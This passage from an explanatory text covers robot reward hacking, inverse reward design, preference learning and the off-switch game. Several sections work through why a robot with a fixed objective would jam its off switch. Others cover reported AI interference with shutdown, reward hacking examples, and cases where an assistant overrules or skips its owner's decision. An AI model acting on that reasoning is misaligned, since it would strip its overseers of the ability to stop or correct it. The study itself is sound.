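More human checking would catch many cases. OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, and a person looking at Bora's humanoid would almost certainly notice the twisted waist. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward hacking as a daily practical problem and advises engineers to log measures of the real task separately from the reward. Those measures help only if they cover what went wrong. Luo and colleagues' success rate measured the real task, but it rose while the robot was opening more of the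 wrong drawers.

This evidence doesn't show how often robots hack their rewards. Collections such as *AI Finds A Way* include stories because they are surprising, and experiments with planted loopholes show what learning software does with a loophole, but not how many loopholes an ordinary reward has. Dharna and colleagues report that most experienced developers expect a new reward function to have loopholes. None of the cases here involved a household robot on sale.

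### Why a fixed-procedure vacuum cannot do it

A vacuum that only follows a fixed procedure has no score to raise and does not search for better behaviour. If its bin leaks and it picks up the same dust twice, the bin is broken, but the vacuum will not learn to leak more dust so that it can collect it again. Russell and Norvig make a related point about a clock built to adjust itself on the date its owner flies to Australia. The clock behaves successfully, but the intelligence seems to belong to its designer.

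Robots that plan routes fall somewhere in between. Such a robot can exploit its score only through the choices its planner makes, so one that plans only routes cannot decide to empty the bin onto the floor. But it might still find a loophole in the map. If its maker scored it on the percentage of the mapped area it had cleaned, the highest-scoring plan could be to never look behind a curtain, because an undiscovered alcove wouldn't count as uncleaned. Requiring the robot to explore first would close that loophole.

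### Designing for the number on the box

Makers also search among possible designs, and the figure they try to raise may not be the one owners care about. For robot vacuums, one prominent figure is suction pressure in pascals (Pa). *What Is Vacuum Cleaner Suction Power (Pa)*, a page from Narwal, which sells these robots, explains that testers seal the intake, run the motor at full speed and read the pressure gauge. No air flows through the machine during this test, so it could not pick up any dust while the figure is measured. Narwal acknowledges that the number looks great in marketing and that the intake is not sealed in a living room.

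According to Narwal, 2,000 Pa of suction was respectable for a top model in 2019. TechRadar's *How much suction do you need on a robovac* says the highest figure was 10,000 Pa until several brands introduced 20,000 Pa models in early 2025. TechRadar's *The 3 biggest lies robot vacuum brands are telling us* puts the latest Roborock and Dreame models at 35,000 Pa. The site's tester did not see cleaning improve nearly as fast as suction.

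That is one outlet's experience, not a controlled comparison, but there is a good physical reason to believe it. Picking up debris takes moving air as well as pressure. *Test Bench 0.7*, an account of testing methods from the review site RTINGS, gives the example of the Shark Wandvac, a handheld vacuum. Its narrow inlet seals completely against the test rig and produces a very high suction reading, but little air moves through it, and the vacuum picks up far less than a full-sized machine.

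Higher suction may help in deep carpet, and a maker can improve the brushes as well as the motor. Makers still have an incentive to raise suction ratings, because buyers can compare pascals in a shop but not how clean their floors would be.

Vacuum Wars, an independent tester, runs each robot on a carpet for a fixed time and weighs its dustbin before and after, usually three times. Dust in the bin is the same proxy that the hypothetical robot exploited by dumping. The proxy is much safer here because the robot isn't learning from the result, although a maker who knew the test could still tune a brush to that carpet.

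## Inferring wishes from objectives, goals and demonstrations

A robot's maker, unlike Osei in her simulation, usually doesn't know every loophole in advance, so a patched reward will probably still be wrong somewhere. Another approach is for the software to treat the written reward as evidence of what people want, much like an intact vase in a busy walkway, rather than as final. Spoken requests and demonstrations, in which a person does the task as an example, can also serve as evidence.

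### A reward written for a different room

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from how engineers write rewards. An engineer tests the robot in the settings she has in mind and adjusts the reward until it behaves well. The finished reward is good evidence of what she wants in those settings, but poor evidence about anything they did not contain. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. Her test ground has no lava, so she doesn't think to penalize it. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

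Inverse reward design works backwards from the reward Alice wrote to the rewards she might have meant. This requires an assumption about how she chooses what to write:

probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the training setting)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function, so a reward becomes much more probable when the behaviour it produces is somewhat better. The true value depends on what Alice wants, regardless of the reward she wrote. β (beta) is her skill at choosing rewards. At β = 0 she picks rewards at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably she picks one that works well in training.

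Suppose the training home has a doormat and the designer can write one of two rewards, one that makes the robot cross the doormat and one that makes it go round. Suppose also that going round is worth 8 whether or not owners mind the robot crossing, while crossing is worth 10 if they don't mind and 5 if they do. With β = 1, the designer would write the crossing reward about 88% of the time if owners don't mind, and about 5% of the time if they do. A robot that began with even odds and found the crossing reward in its software should be about 95% confident that owners don't mind.

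If the training home has no doormat, both rewards produce the same behaviour there. The designer is then equally likely to write either one, whatever owners want, so the robot's odds about what owners want stay even. The reward may well include a number for doormats, but that number isn't evidence of what anyone wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the robot's inference about what its designer wants to the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would normally have said so. Similarly, the robot's conclusion depends on what else the designer could have written.

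An exact calculation is impractical because it requires working out how the robot would have behaved under every reward Alice could have written. The researchers tried two shortcuts. The first uses only a sample of the possible rewards. The second treats the behaviour that the written reward produces in training as if Alice had demonstrated it, and applies an existing method for learning from demonstrations. In the second shortcut, a higher β is equivalent to more demonstrations.

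### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a gridworld where the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass and the test maps were 5% lava. They counted how often the robot entered a lava square. In the simplest version, the software had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. The robot that followed the reward as written drove into lava, while the one using inverse reward design reliably avoided it.

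A second version imitated reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain throughout training, but in the test lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. Because a reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, the robot using inverse reward design preferred a target that registered on both. It entered the lava squares less often than the robot that took its reward literally.

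In a more realistic version, the software had only 50 noisy measurements of each square and no indicator for lava. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. The robot still avoided lava, since rewards that would have penalized lava's unusual measurements fitted the training just as well as the designer's reward. All the methods did much worse when the software first classified each square as one of the three known terrains and then scored the label. It sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the label did not record how unusual the measurements were. A vacuum that classifies every floor as "tile", "wood" or "carpet" could similarly discard the evidence that a floor is of a new type.

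The robot's caution depended on how it chose a route as well as on the inference. A robot that averages over all the rewards Alice might have meant acts as if the average were the true reward and ignores its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample plausible rewards and choose the route that did best under the worst of them. They acknowledge that such a robot will also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

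### The unfamiliar rug

A cleaning robot meets a rug unlike anything in the home where its designer tested it. Crossing the rug saves time worth 2 points, but costs 50 if the rug is delicate. Going round scores 0. The training home had no such rug, so the written reward cannot settle the matter. If the robot estimates a 5% chance of harm, crossing is worth, on average,

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6

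The robot should therefore make a detour or ask. The break-even point is a chance of harm of 2/52, or about 3.8%.

Asking is often the better choice. If the owner always answers correctly, the robot crosses in 95% of cases and goes round in the rest, so asking is worth 1.9 minus a penalty for interrupting the owner. The robot should ask unless that penalty exceeds 1.9. At a 1% chance of harm, crossing without asking is worth 1.48 and asking is worth 1.98 minus the penalty, so the robot should ask only if the penalty is below 0.5. The penalty could easily be higher than that if the owner is in a meeting.

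A robot that plans for the worst case would go round the rug whether the chance of it being delicate was 5% or 0.1%, provided that one of the rewards in its sample treated the rug as delicate. In a home full of unfamiliar rugs, it would clean very little carpet. Averaging over the rewards avoids this, but the robot's choice then depends on whether 5% is a reasonable estimate, since at 3% it would cross the rug. As with the missing doormat, the written reward doesn't help set this number, which has to come from somewhere else, such as records of rugs in other homes. Inverse reward design can show that the designer's wishes are uncertain here, but someone still has to decide how likely unfamiliar things are to be fragile.

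### Questions for the designer

Asking the designer about behaviour she would never choose can reveal more about what she wants. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, point out that a finished reward reveals only which behaviour she considers best in training. In their example, Alice is designing a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best flight on the training list, a $7 daytime non-stop. She doesn't notice that she forgot to penalize overnight flights, and the program later buys a cheap one.

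Under their method, Alice would have chosen between two rewards, one that picks a $6 flight and another that picks an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't buy either, since the $7 flight is better, but her choice of the $8 one reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. With simulated designers, as few as five small, randomly selected questions like this led to better behaviour in new settings than ordinary inverse reward design. Selecting questions for how much they would reveal improved the results further.

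This works for flights because the training list includes overnight ones. If a training home has no rugs, the robot won't encounter one under any reward, so the designer's choice between two rewards cannot show what she thinks about rugs. A maker would need to test the robot in more varied rooms before such questions could help.

Designers can also keep most of a written reward and correct only the parts that cause trouble. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes asking people to compare a system's behavior under the written reward with that of a supplied reference system. The software then lowers the written reward only for steps where it was too high. In one example, a traffic system rewarded for average speed could lead cars to block the on-ramps to a highway.

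### When users misjudge the robot

Owners can misstate what they want even with a simple goal that requires no formula, such as "make a cup of tea". Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, argue that people choose an instruction by predicting what the robot will do with it, and often predict wrongly because they misunderstand the robot. They argue that most research overlooks this cause and blames the difficulty of writing reward functions, which they consider less basic.

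In an example from Mechergui and Sreedharan, a user asks for tea, and the robot uses the nearest leaves, some low-quality ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted good leaves, but forgot to say so or never imagined the robot would use the others. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned if the robot could achieve it without achieving the user's true goal.

Asking "Is that all you want?" would not help, because nobody remembers to specify that tea should contain water. People can answer a more specific question, such as whether they would mind tea made without water, but the robot could ask an enormous number of those. To narrow them down, the method uses a plan that the user supplies. Here the plan is to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot cannot climb ladders, which the user doesn't know. The plan is useless as a set of instructions,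 but it still shows what result the user expects. The software proceeds as follows:

1. It checks that the robot can achieve the stated goal at all.
2. It simulates the user's plan in the world as the user imagines it, and lists everything that would be true at the end. There is tea, the tea contains good leaves, the ladder stands by the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder. The true goal must be somewhere in this list.
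3. It looks for a plan that would make the whole list true. If there is one, the robot carries it out without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, it ranks the items by how useful an answer about each would be. An item ranks higher if it would explain why the user's plan is so roundabout. Nobody needs a ladder to make just any tea, but wanting the good leaves would explain it.
5. It asks about the items in that order. It stops when the robot can achieve everything the user has confirmed plus everything it has not yet asked about, or when the user wants something it cannot do.

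Once the user says that using the ladder doesn't matter, the robot can look for another way to reach the leaves. In ten runs of this example, the software asked 4.2 questions on average and at most 8, which is a lot for a task as small as making a cup of tea. The robot might also carry the ladder to the cupboard needlessly, because the ladder's position is on the list and easy to achieve.

Mechergui and Sreedharan then tried the method on 25 standard planning problems, such as delivering packages and running elevators. They deleted one item from each goal and made the simulated user's beliefs about the robot partly wrong. In 13 of the 25 problems, the software needed no questions, even though one of the lists had 69 items. It saved few questions in problems about stacking blocks. In one of them, it asked an average of 6.4 of 7 possible questions. In the worst case, it asked about 29.

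These results assume that the software has an accurate model of what the user believes about the robot, which would be hard to get in a real home. Most of the Lausanne households could not make sense of their vacuum's movements, so they could hardly have explained how they expected it to carry out a plan.

A second paper, *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), extends the argument to reward functions. A robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but its supervisor confuses the two. Any reward she would accept as correct makes the robot press the switch she believes is safe, so it ends up in the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward for methods like inverse reward design to find. The outcome she expects, however, stays the same.

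The example depends on the robot being unable to act after it presses a switch, and therefore unable to earn reward. If it could earn reward for being in the safe state, the same reward would work whichever switch led there. The example therefore also supports Russell and Norvig's advice to score results.

In tests on five kinds of gridworld, the software asked a simulated user which states the robot had to reach or avoid. It needed about 1 to 14 questions on average, depending on the map, and never violated the user's expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated about 1 to 6 expectations per problem, but it could not ask questions and left out most of the original method's reasoning about uncertainty.

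Software assistants run into the same problem. In an example from *BASIS* (2026), a user sees an error message about a missing software package and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the user is working in the wrong environment, so reinstalling it doesn't fix the error.

### Not caring or not attending

A person can also show the robot what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations would be close to optimal, and the software uses that reward to plan in situations that nobody demonstrated. *PARAssist* (2026) describes several other sources of evidence. One robot learned a person's preferred order of work by watching them do their share of a task such as making pizza, and another system learned a driving style from choices between pairs of routes. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the person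 and the robot as partners working towards a reward that only the person knows.

Demonstrations can be ambiguous, and more of them do not always help. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person guiding a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The cup stays upright every time, but it passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or they may care a great deal but have been too busy keeping the cup level to think about it. Standard methods assume the person does not care, so the robot learns to carry coffee close to the laptop.

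In Merker and colleagues' model, each feature's influence on the demonstrations depends on its importance to the person multiplied by the attention they paid to it. The product is 0 if the laptop's importance is 10 and the attention is 0, and also if the importance is 0 and the attention is 10. No number of demonstrations given in the same way can distinguish these two cases.

Ambiguity-sensitive querying first looks for features that the demonstrations may not have conveyed. It measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the software compares this variation with the variation in simulated demonstrations, some of which take the feature into account and some of which ignore it.

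Suppose the cup passes the laptop at 12, 35, 20, 48 and 15 centimetres in five demonstrations. If a spread this wide occurs in 30% of the simulated sets that ignore the laptop and 2% of those that take it into account, the software should raise the probability that the demonstrations did not convey what to do about the laptop from 50% to about 94%. The software still cannot determine why, so the robot tells the person, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations that take this distance into account. The software then calculates the reward using the new demonstrations for the laptop and mainly the old ones for everything else.

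The researchers first tested this on a simulated arm. Each simulated person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, followed by up to five more. Asking about the features that the variance test identified generally produced a better reward than asking about random ones. When two features were neglected, the size of the advantage depended on which two. The method also worked with four irrelevant objects on the table, after a language model had removed them from the list of features to check. These tests favoured the method because each simulated person either attended to a feature consistently or ignored it completely.

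### Twelve people and a real arm

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm carrying a mug. Each person received three kinds of request for corrective demonstrations. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations, in another it first showed what it had learned so far, and in the third it named the feature it was uncertain about.

| Type of request | Average change in the quality of the learned reward | Average workload (out of 100) | People who preferred it |
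|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Robot shows its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The reward improved only when the robot named the feature. The improvement was statistically significant but small, on a scale where a change of 1 covers the whole range from the worst behaviour to the best. Workload and preference did not differ significantly. Some people liked seeing a concrete mistake they could repair, although they often misjudged which feature the robot had got wrong.

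Most of the improvement came from how the software used the demonstrations. When it weighted the old and new demonstrations equally for every feature, the change after naming the feature was −0.017, no better than with the other requests. When it applied the special weighting to all three requests, their results no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature did lead people to concentrate on it and let the others vary more, but its main benefit was to justify relying on the new demonstrations for that feature.

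The study did not test the whole method. The robot always named the correct feature, so the results do not show how well the variance test works on real people. The researchers had also told all 12 participants in advance to keep the mug away from electronics and people. Everyone therefore had reason to care about the laptop, and the study could not show whether the robot can recognise someone who doesn't. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters, which seems sensible because answering "no" is much quicker than guiding the arm across the table three more times.

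### Missing features and inconsistent people

All these methods can infer only wishes that their software can represent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if Lavaland's software had recorded terrain only as a colour value, probably no reward it considered would have come close to the true one. Likewise, the variance test will never prompt a question about noise if the software doesn't measure how loudly the arm sets down the cup.

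Adding features slows the calculation and increases the number of questions, so Merker and colleagues had a language model decide which features were worth checking. Its instructions referred to what "a typical human" would consider necessary for the task. That is reasonable for a laptop, but many household wishes are not typical. Someone might want the robot to keep well away from a grandmother's chipped mug, and a filter based on typical people could remove the mug from the list before the robot could ask about it.

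People are also less consistent than the models assume. The formula for Alice allows only unsystematic mistakes, one of the limitations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list. If a designer forgets about noise in every reward she writes, software that treats those rewards as independent evidence will become more and more confident that noise doesn't matter. Attention can also change during a demonstration, for instance if someone watches the laptop closely until the phone rings, but the variance test assumes it stays constant.

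### How many questions are too many?

A robot can correct some of these errors by asking questions, but answering them takes up the time that the robot was supposed to save. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *EgoAsk* with 18 people who tidied everyday objects in a laboratory furnished like a home. The participants wore smart glasses that shared their view with a robot, and they taught the robot things such as who owned a cup and where the cup belonged. Each person tried three arrangements: deciding what to teach, answering questions after tidying, and answering questions while tidying. The table gives their average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, where higher numbers are worse.

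| | Person decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Effort of working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Need to recall what happened | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Questions did not reduce the overall workload, but they relieved people of deciding what to teach. One participant realised that the everyday use of a laptop was worth explaining only when the robot asked about it. This supports Mechergui and Sreedharan's point that people leave out what seems obvious to them. Interruption did not differ significantly across the three arrangements, though a direct comparison suggested that questions during the task interrupted people more than questions afterwards.

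The questions would probably become more tiresome with daily use than the study suggests. The robot could ask up to three about each object, so tidying five objects could involve fifteen questions. The participants were aged 19 to 33, spent about an hour on the whole session and only imagined that the objects were theirs. Even then, one participant thought only a few of the objects were worth asking about. The glasses also sent video of everything in front of the wearer to the researchers' server, which many households would not accept just to have objects put in the right place.

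### Can a robot know one home well?

A household robot does have the advantage of serving very few people. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, argue that a robot in a particular home can model its users' values closely because it operates in a much narrower setting than a general-purpose chatbot. It could learn whether the family is vegetarian, whether people take off their shoes at the door and what each person likes. They focus on proactive robots, which decide what needs doing without waiting for a request. Without a stated goal, such a robot depends entirely on its model of the user.

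The argument is plausible for things that happen often. Someone who makes coffee at eight every morning provides hundreds of examples a year, and the robot doesn't need data on how anyone else makes coffee. Rare events are harder to learn from. If the family has guests once a month, the robot observes only twelve such evenings a year, and they may have little in common. A chatbot has less information about each user, but it can draw on data about what millions of other people want. A household robot would probably need that general data as well.

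Patel and Chernova tested several methods in three simulated households over several weeks. The robot watched a simulated user move objects around the home, predicted what the user would need next and moved it first. A language model then chose whether the user accepted the change, undid it or took the object somewhere else. Two earlier methods had scored above 0.6 out of 1 when researchers compared their predictions with recordings of people's days. With a user who reacted, they scored 0.216 and 0.002. The second method added about 160 moves for every 100 that the user would have made without the robot.

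The study's own method did much better. It groups a user's movements into activities such as breakfast, learns the usual steps in each and avoids repeating actions that the user has just rejected. It saved the user 17.7% of their moves, after subtracting those spent undoing its mistakes, compared with 44.4% for a robot with perfect foresight. It also left objects in the wrong place for 11.7% of the user's moves. On a day with 60 moves, it would save about 11 and make about 7 more awkward. Whether the help outweighs the errors depends on how annoying it is to look for a cereal bowl that the robot has put away, which the study did not measure.

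These results give only limited support to the argument about knowing one home well. The robot learned where objects go and when, but not what the user values. A habit can also differ from a wish. A user who eats cereal every morning because there is no time to cook might prefer an omelette, as Patel and Chernova recognise in a similar example. If the robot took over part of the work, the user might start cooking omelettes, and the robot's record of past breakfasts would be a poor guide. The simulated users could not take up new goals, so the tests left out one of the main ways people adapt to help.

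The robot's own actions also make the evidence harder to interpret, because once it starts helping, it no longer sees what the user would have done alone. In a version of the test with a simpler simulated user, the researchers' method saved 36.1% of moves if the robot only watched until the last five days, compared with 30.8% if it had been acting and retraining along the way, but the robot that had only watched also misplaced more objects.

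The tests modelled one user at a time, and Patel and Chernova acknowledge that several users make the problem substantially harder. The robot then has to learn what each person wants and needs a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Relatives, caregivers and doctors may also have a say. A caregiver might want an elderly person to keep fetching their own cup to preserve their independence, while the person would prefer the robot to bring it. Observing them both more closely would not settle which of them the robot should obey.

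Even a good model of one person can go out of date. Pregnancy led one of Zengin's participants to want the living room left alone. A robot that had learned her preferences during the previous year would have had plenty of evidence that she wanted it cleaned.

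## The coffee robot and its off switch

When a robot acts on an out-of-date guess about its owner, the owner can switch it off. Alan Turing raised this remedy for thinking machines in a 1951 radio talk, though Russell notes in IEEE Spectrum that Turing had little confidence in it. The remedy works only if the robot leaves the switch alone, and Russell argues that a capable robot with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, would have a reason to interfere with the switch.

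### Why a robot might protect its switch

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering a cup of coffee and has no other objective. If it goes straight to the kitchen, there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, so it earns 8 points on average. If it jams its switch first, the delay reduces the reward by half a point but the coffee always arrives, so it earns 9.5. The robot therefore jams the switch, and would leave it alone only if the chance of being switched off were below 5%.

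A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no fear of death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's summary: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies in IEEE Spectrum that nobody needs to build one in, because staying switched on helps a machine achieve almost any objective.

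The argument has four premises. The right-hand column is inferred from how household robots generally work.

| Premise | Does it hold for robots now sold? |
|---|---|
| The robot plans, comparing courses of action by how well they achieve its objective | In part. Vacuums that map the home plan routes, while simpler ones follow a fixed procedure |
| It models its own shutdown | Generally not. A map for route planning contains walls and rugs, but no hand reaching for the power button |
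| It can affect whether the shutdown happens | Barely. It can drive under a bed, but it cannot jam a switch |
| It is certain of its objective | In effect, yes, if it plans. The planner has one score and no alternatives to it |

LeCun's description therefore fits a robot vacuum well. The vacuum keeps itself running by returning to its dock before the battery runs out, but only because engineers wrote that rule. A robot with an arm and a vision-language model would come closer to meeting all four premises, since the model's training data would probably include a lot about switches and plugs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) notes that, in experiments, some current AI systems have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

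A designer might try to fix the problem by giving the robot points whenever someone switches it off. If it gets fewer points than it expects from making coffee, it still has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. If it gets more, it has a reason to provoke its owner into pressing it, perhaps by pouring coffee on the carpet. If the points are equal, the robot is indifferent to being switched off, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that earlier work on the problem achieved indifference at best.

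Benavoli and colleagues summarise a more general result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. A robot that prefers its off button unpressed will try to stop it being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. Any robot discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

### A reward that only the person knows

Russell proposes dropping the assumption that the robot is certain of its objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, in the economist's sense of a decision problem with more than one participant. A person and a robot act in the same surroundings and observe each other's actions. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences. The person knows those preferences, but the robot starts with only a set of possibilities and a probability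 for each. It can earn a high reward only by working out what the person wants.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that watched someone head for the coffee machine every morning and adopted their reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning instead rewards the robot when the person gets coffee.

The other difference is that the shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot, because she benefits later from what it learns. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as efficiently as if the robot were not there, but someone quickly making herself a cup of coffee is a poor teacher. She would do better to explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it practise, even if the first cups are undrinkable.

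An example in the paper shows how a person can benefit from teaching a robot her preferences. She makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

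Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching by demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly generated sets of preferences. Demonstrations chosen to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than efficient demonstrations. In one case, the efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher also visited another good area.

The demonstrators in these tests were software. Real people may need more guidance, as did the people who taught the robot arm to carry a mug. The best solutions to the game also assume that both sides follow a strategy worked out together in advance, which the researchers accept is not feasible in practice.

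### The value of letting the person decide

The off-switch game is a small version of this cooperative game. The robot has a plan and three choices: it can carry out the plan without giving the person a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The plan is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot knows only the probabilities of different values of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the value of deferring as

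Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead when it is worth U to her. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better of the other two choices. The robot should wait whenever Δ is positive.

Suppose a robot is about to grind coffee late in the evening. It estimates a 60% chance that its owner would be glad of the coffee, which makes the plan worth +10. There is a 40% chance that she cares much more about quiet at this hour, which makes it worth −20. Its choices have these values:

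- Making the coffee now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if she always decides correctly.

The value of deferring is therefore 6 − 0 = 6. The researchers prove that when the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the other choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

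The proof assumes that the owner's decision carries information about what she wants. If a loose wire switched the robot off half the time, regardless of what she wanted, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

Owners sometimes make mistakes. If this one misjudges 10% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, she allows 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6. It remains the best choice until her error rate reaches about 43%.

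The robot's confidence matters more. The table shows what happens as it becomes surer that she wants the coffee:

| Robot's confidence that coffee is worth +10 | Make it now | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the owner errs one time in ten, the robot should stop waiting once its confidence passes about 94.7%. A robot with a fixed objective is always at 100% confidence. At that level, every press of the switch would be a mistake, so acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9.

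A designer can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that asking has no downside, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) points out that its main results depend on this assumption. If annoying the owner with a question subtracts 1 point, a robot that is 95% confident gains nothing by asking, even if the owner never makes mistakes.

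### Mistaken and uninformed people

Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that when people's orders do not always match their preferences, a robot that correctly infers the preferences can do better than one that always obeys. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

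Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how few mistakes it takes for a confident robot to stop deferring. In an example from Russell, a software assistant must decide whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. It estimates that the booking's value to her is between −40 and 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because there is a 60% chance she will approve, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average.

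Neth then gives the assistant a more confident estimate, ranging from −10 to 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so the assistant does better to book without asking if Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. Speech recognition that confused "yes" and "no" once in 80 answers would exceed that threshold. People also lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves, and better speech recognition would not fix that.

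One reply is that an assistant with good reason to be confident should sometimes overrule a doubtful answer. Neth accepts this if the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to keep people safe without requiring designers to specify the right reward. Under this reply, designers must instead specify the right initial beliefs, which is presumably just as hard.

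The owner may also know less than the robot. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The code is either old or modern, which only the assistant knows, and the person's computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, which only the person knows. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
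| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should approve only on version 2, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75. Under the better strategy, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational. In some cases, giving the person more information makes the assistant defer less.

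If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, nothing is lost by letting the person make every decision. A coffee robot could come fairly close to this by announcing that it is about to run the grinder and that the nursery door is open.

### A robot that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as an important limitation. A robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

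Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to the whole approach. A robot defers because the person knows something it does not. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has that reason to defer. If it expects to learn more later, it may already have a reason to avoid a shutdown now. In the coffee example, deferring to an owner who errs one time in ten is worth 4.6. Jamming the switch without losing any value, then learning her wishes perfectly by watching her, would be worth 6.

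This would do little harm if the robot learned the right thing, but it could learn something slightly different from what people want and then have no reason to let them correct it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI. Russell argues that designing a machine to search for human values is real progress. He compares it to writing a method for finding square roots, which is much easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that this could help people build a machine that never needs correcting. But he says that if the method of learning is wrong, the machine will still pursue the wrong result and resist shutdown.

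Their argument is about machines far more capable than a coffee maker, but a simple household robot could also become too confident. Suppose a robot has served coffee at eight every morning for a year and is 99% confident that its owner wants it. By its estimate, making the coffee is worth 9.7, while waiting for her decision is worth 8.89 if she errs one time in ten, so it makes the coffee without waiting. If she then gives up coffee, the robot will still make it. Even if it does wait and she presses the off switch, its software will probably treat the first press as a mistake. A designer could lower the software's confidence over time, but the owner would then have to answer more questions.

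### Starting from the wrong beliefs

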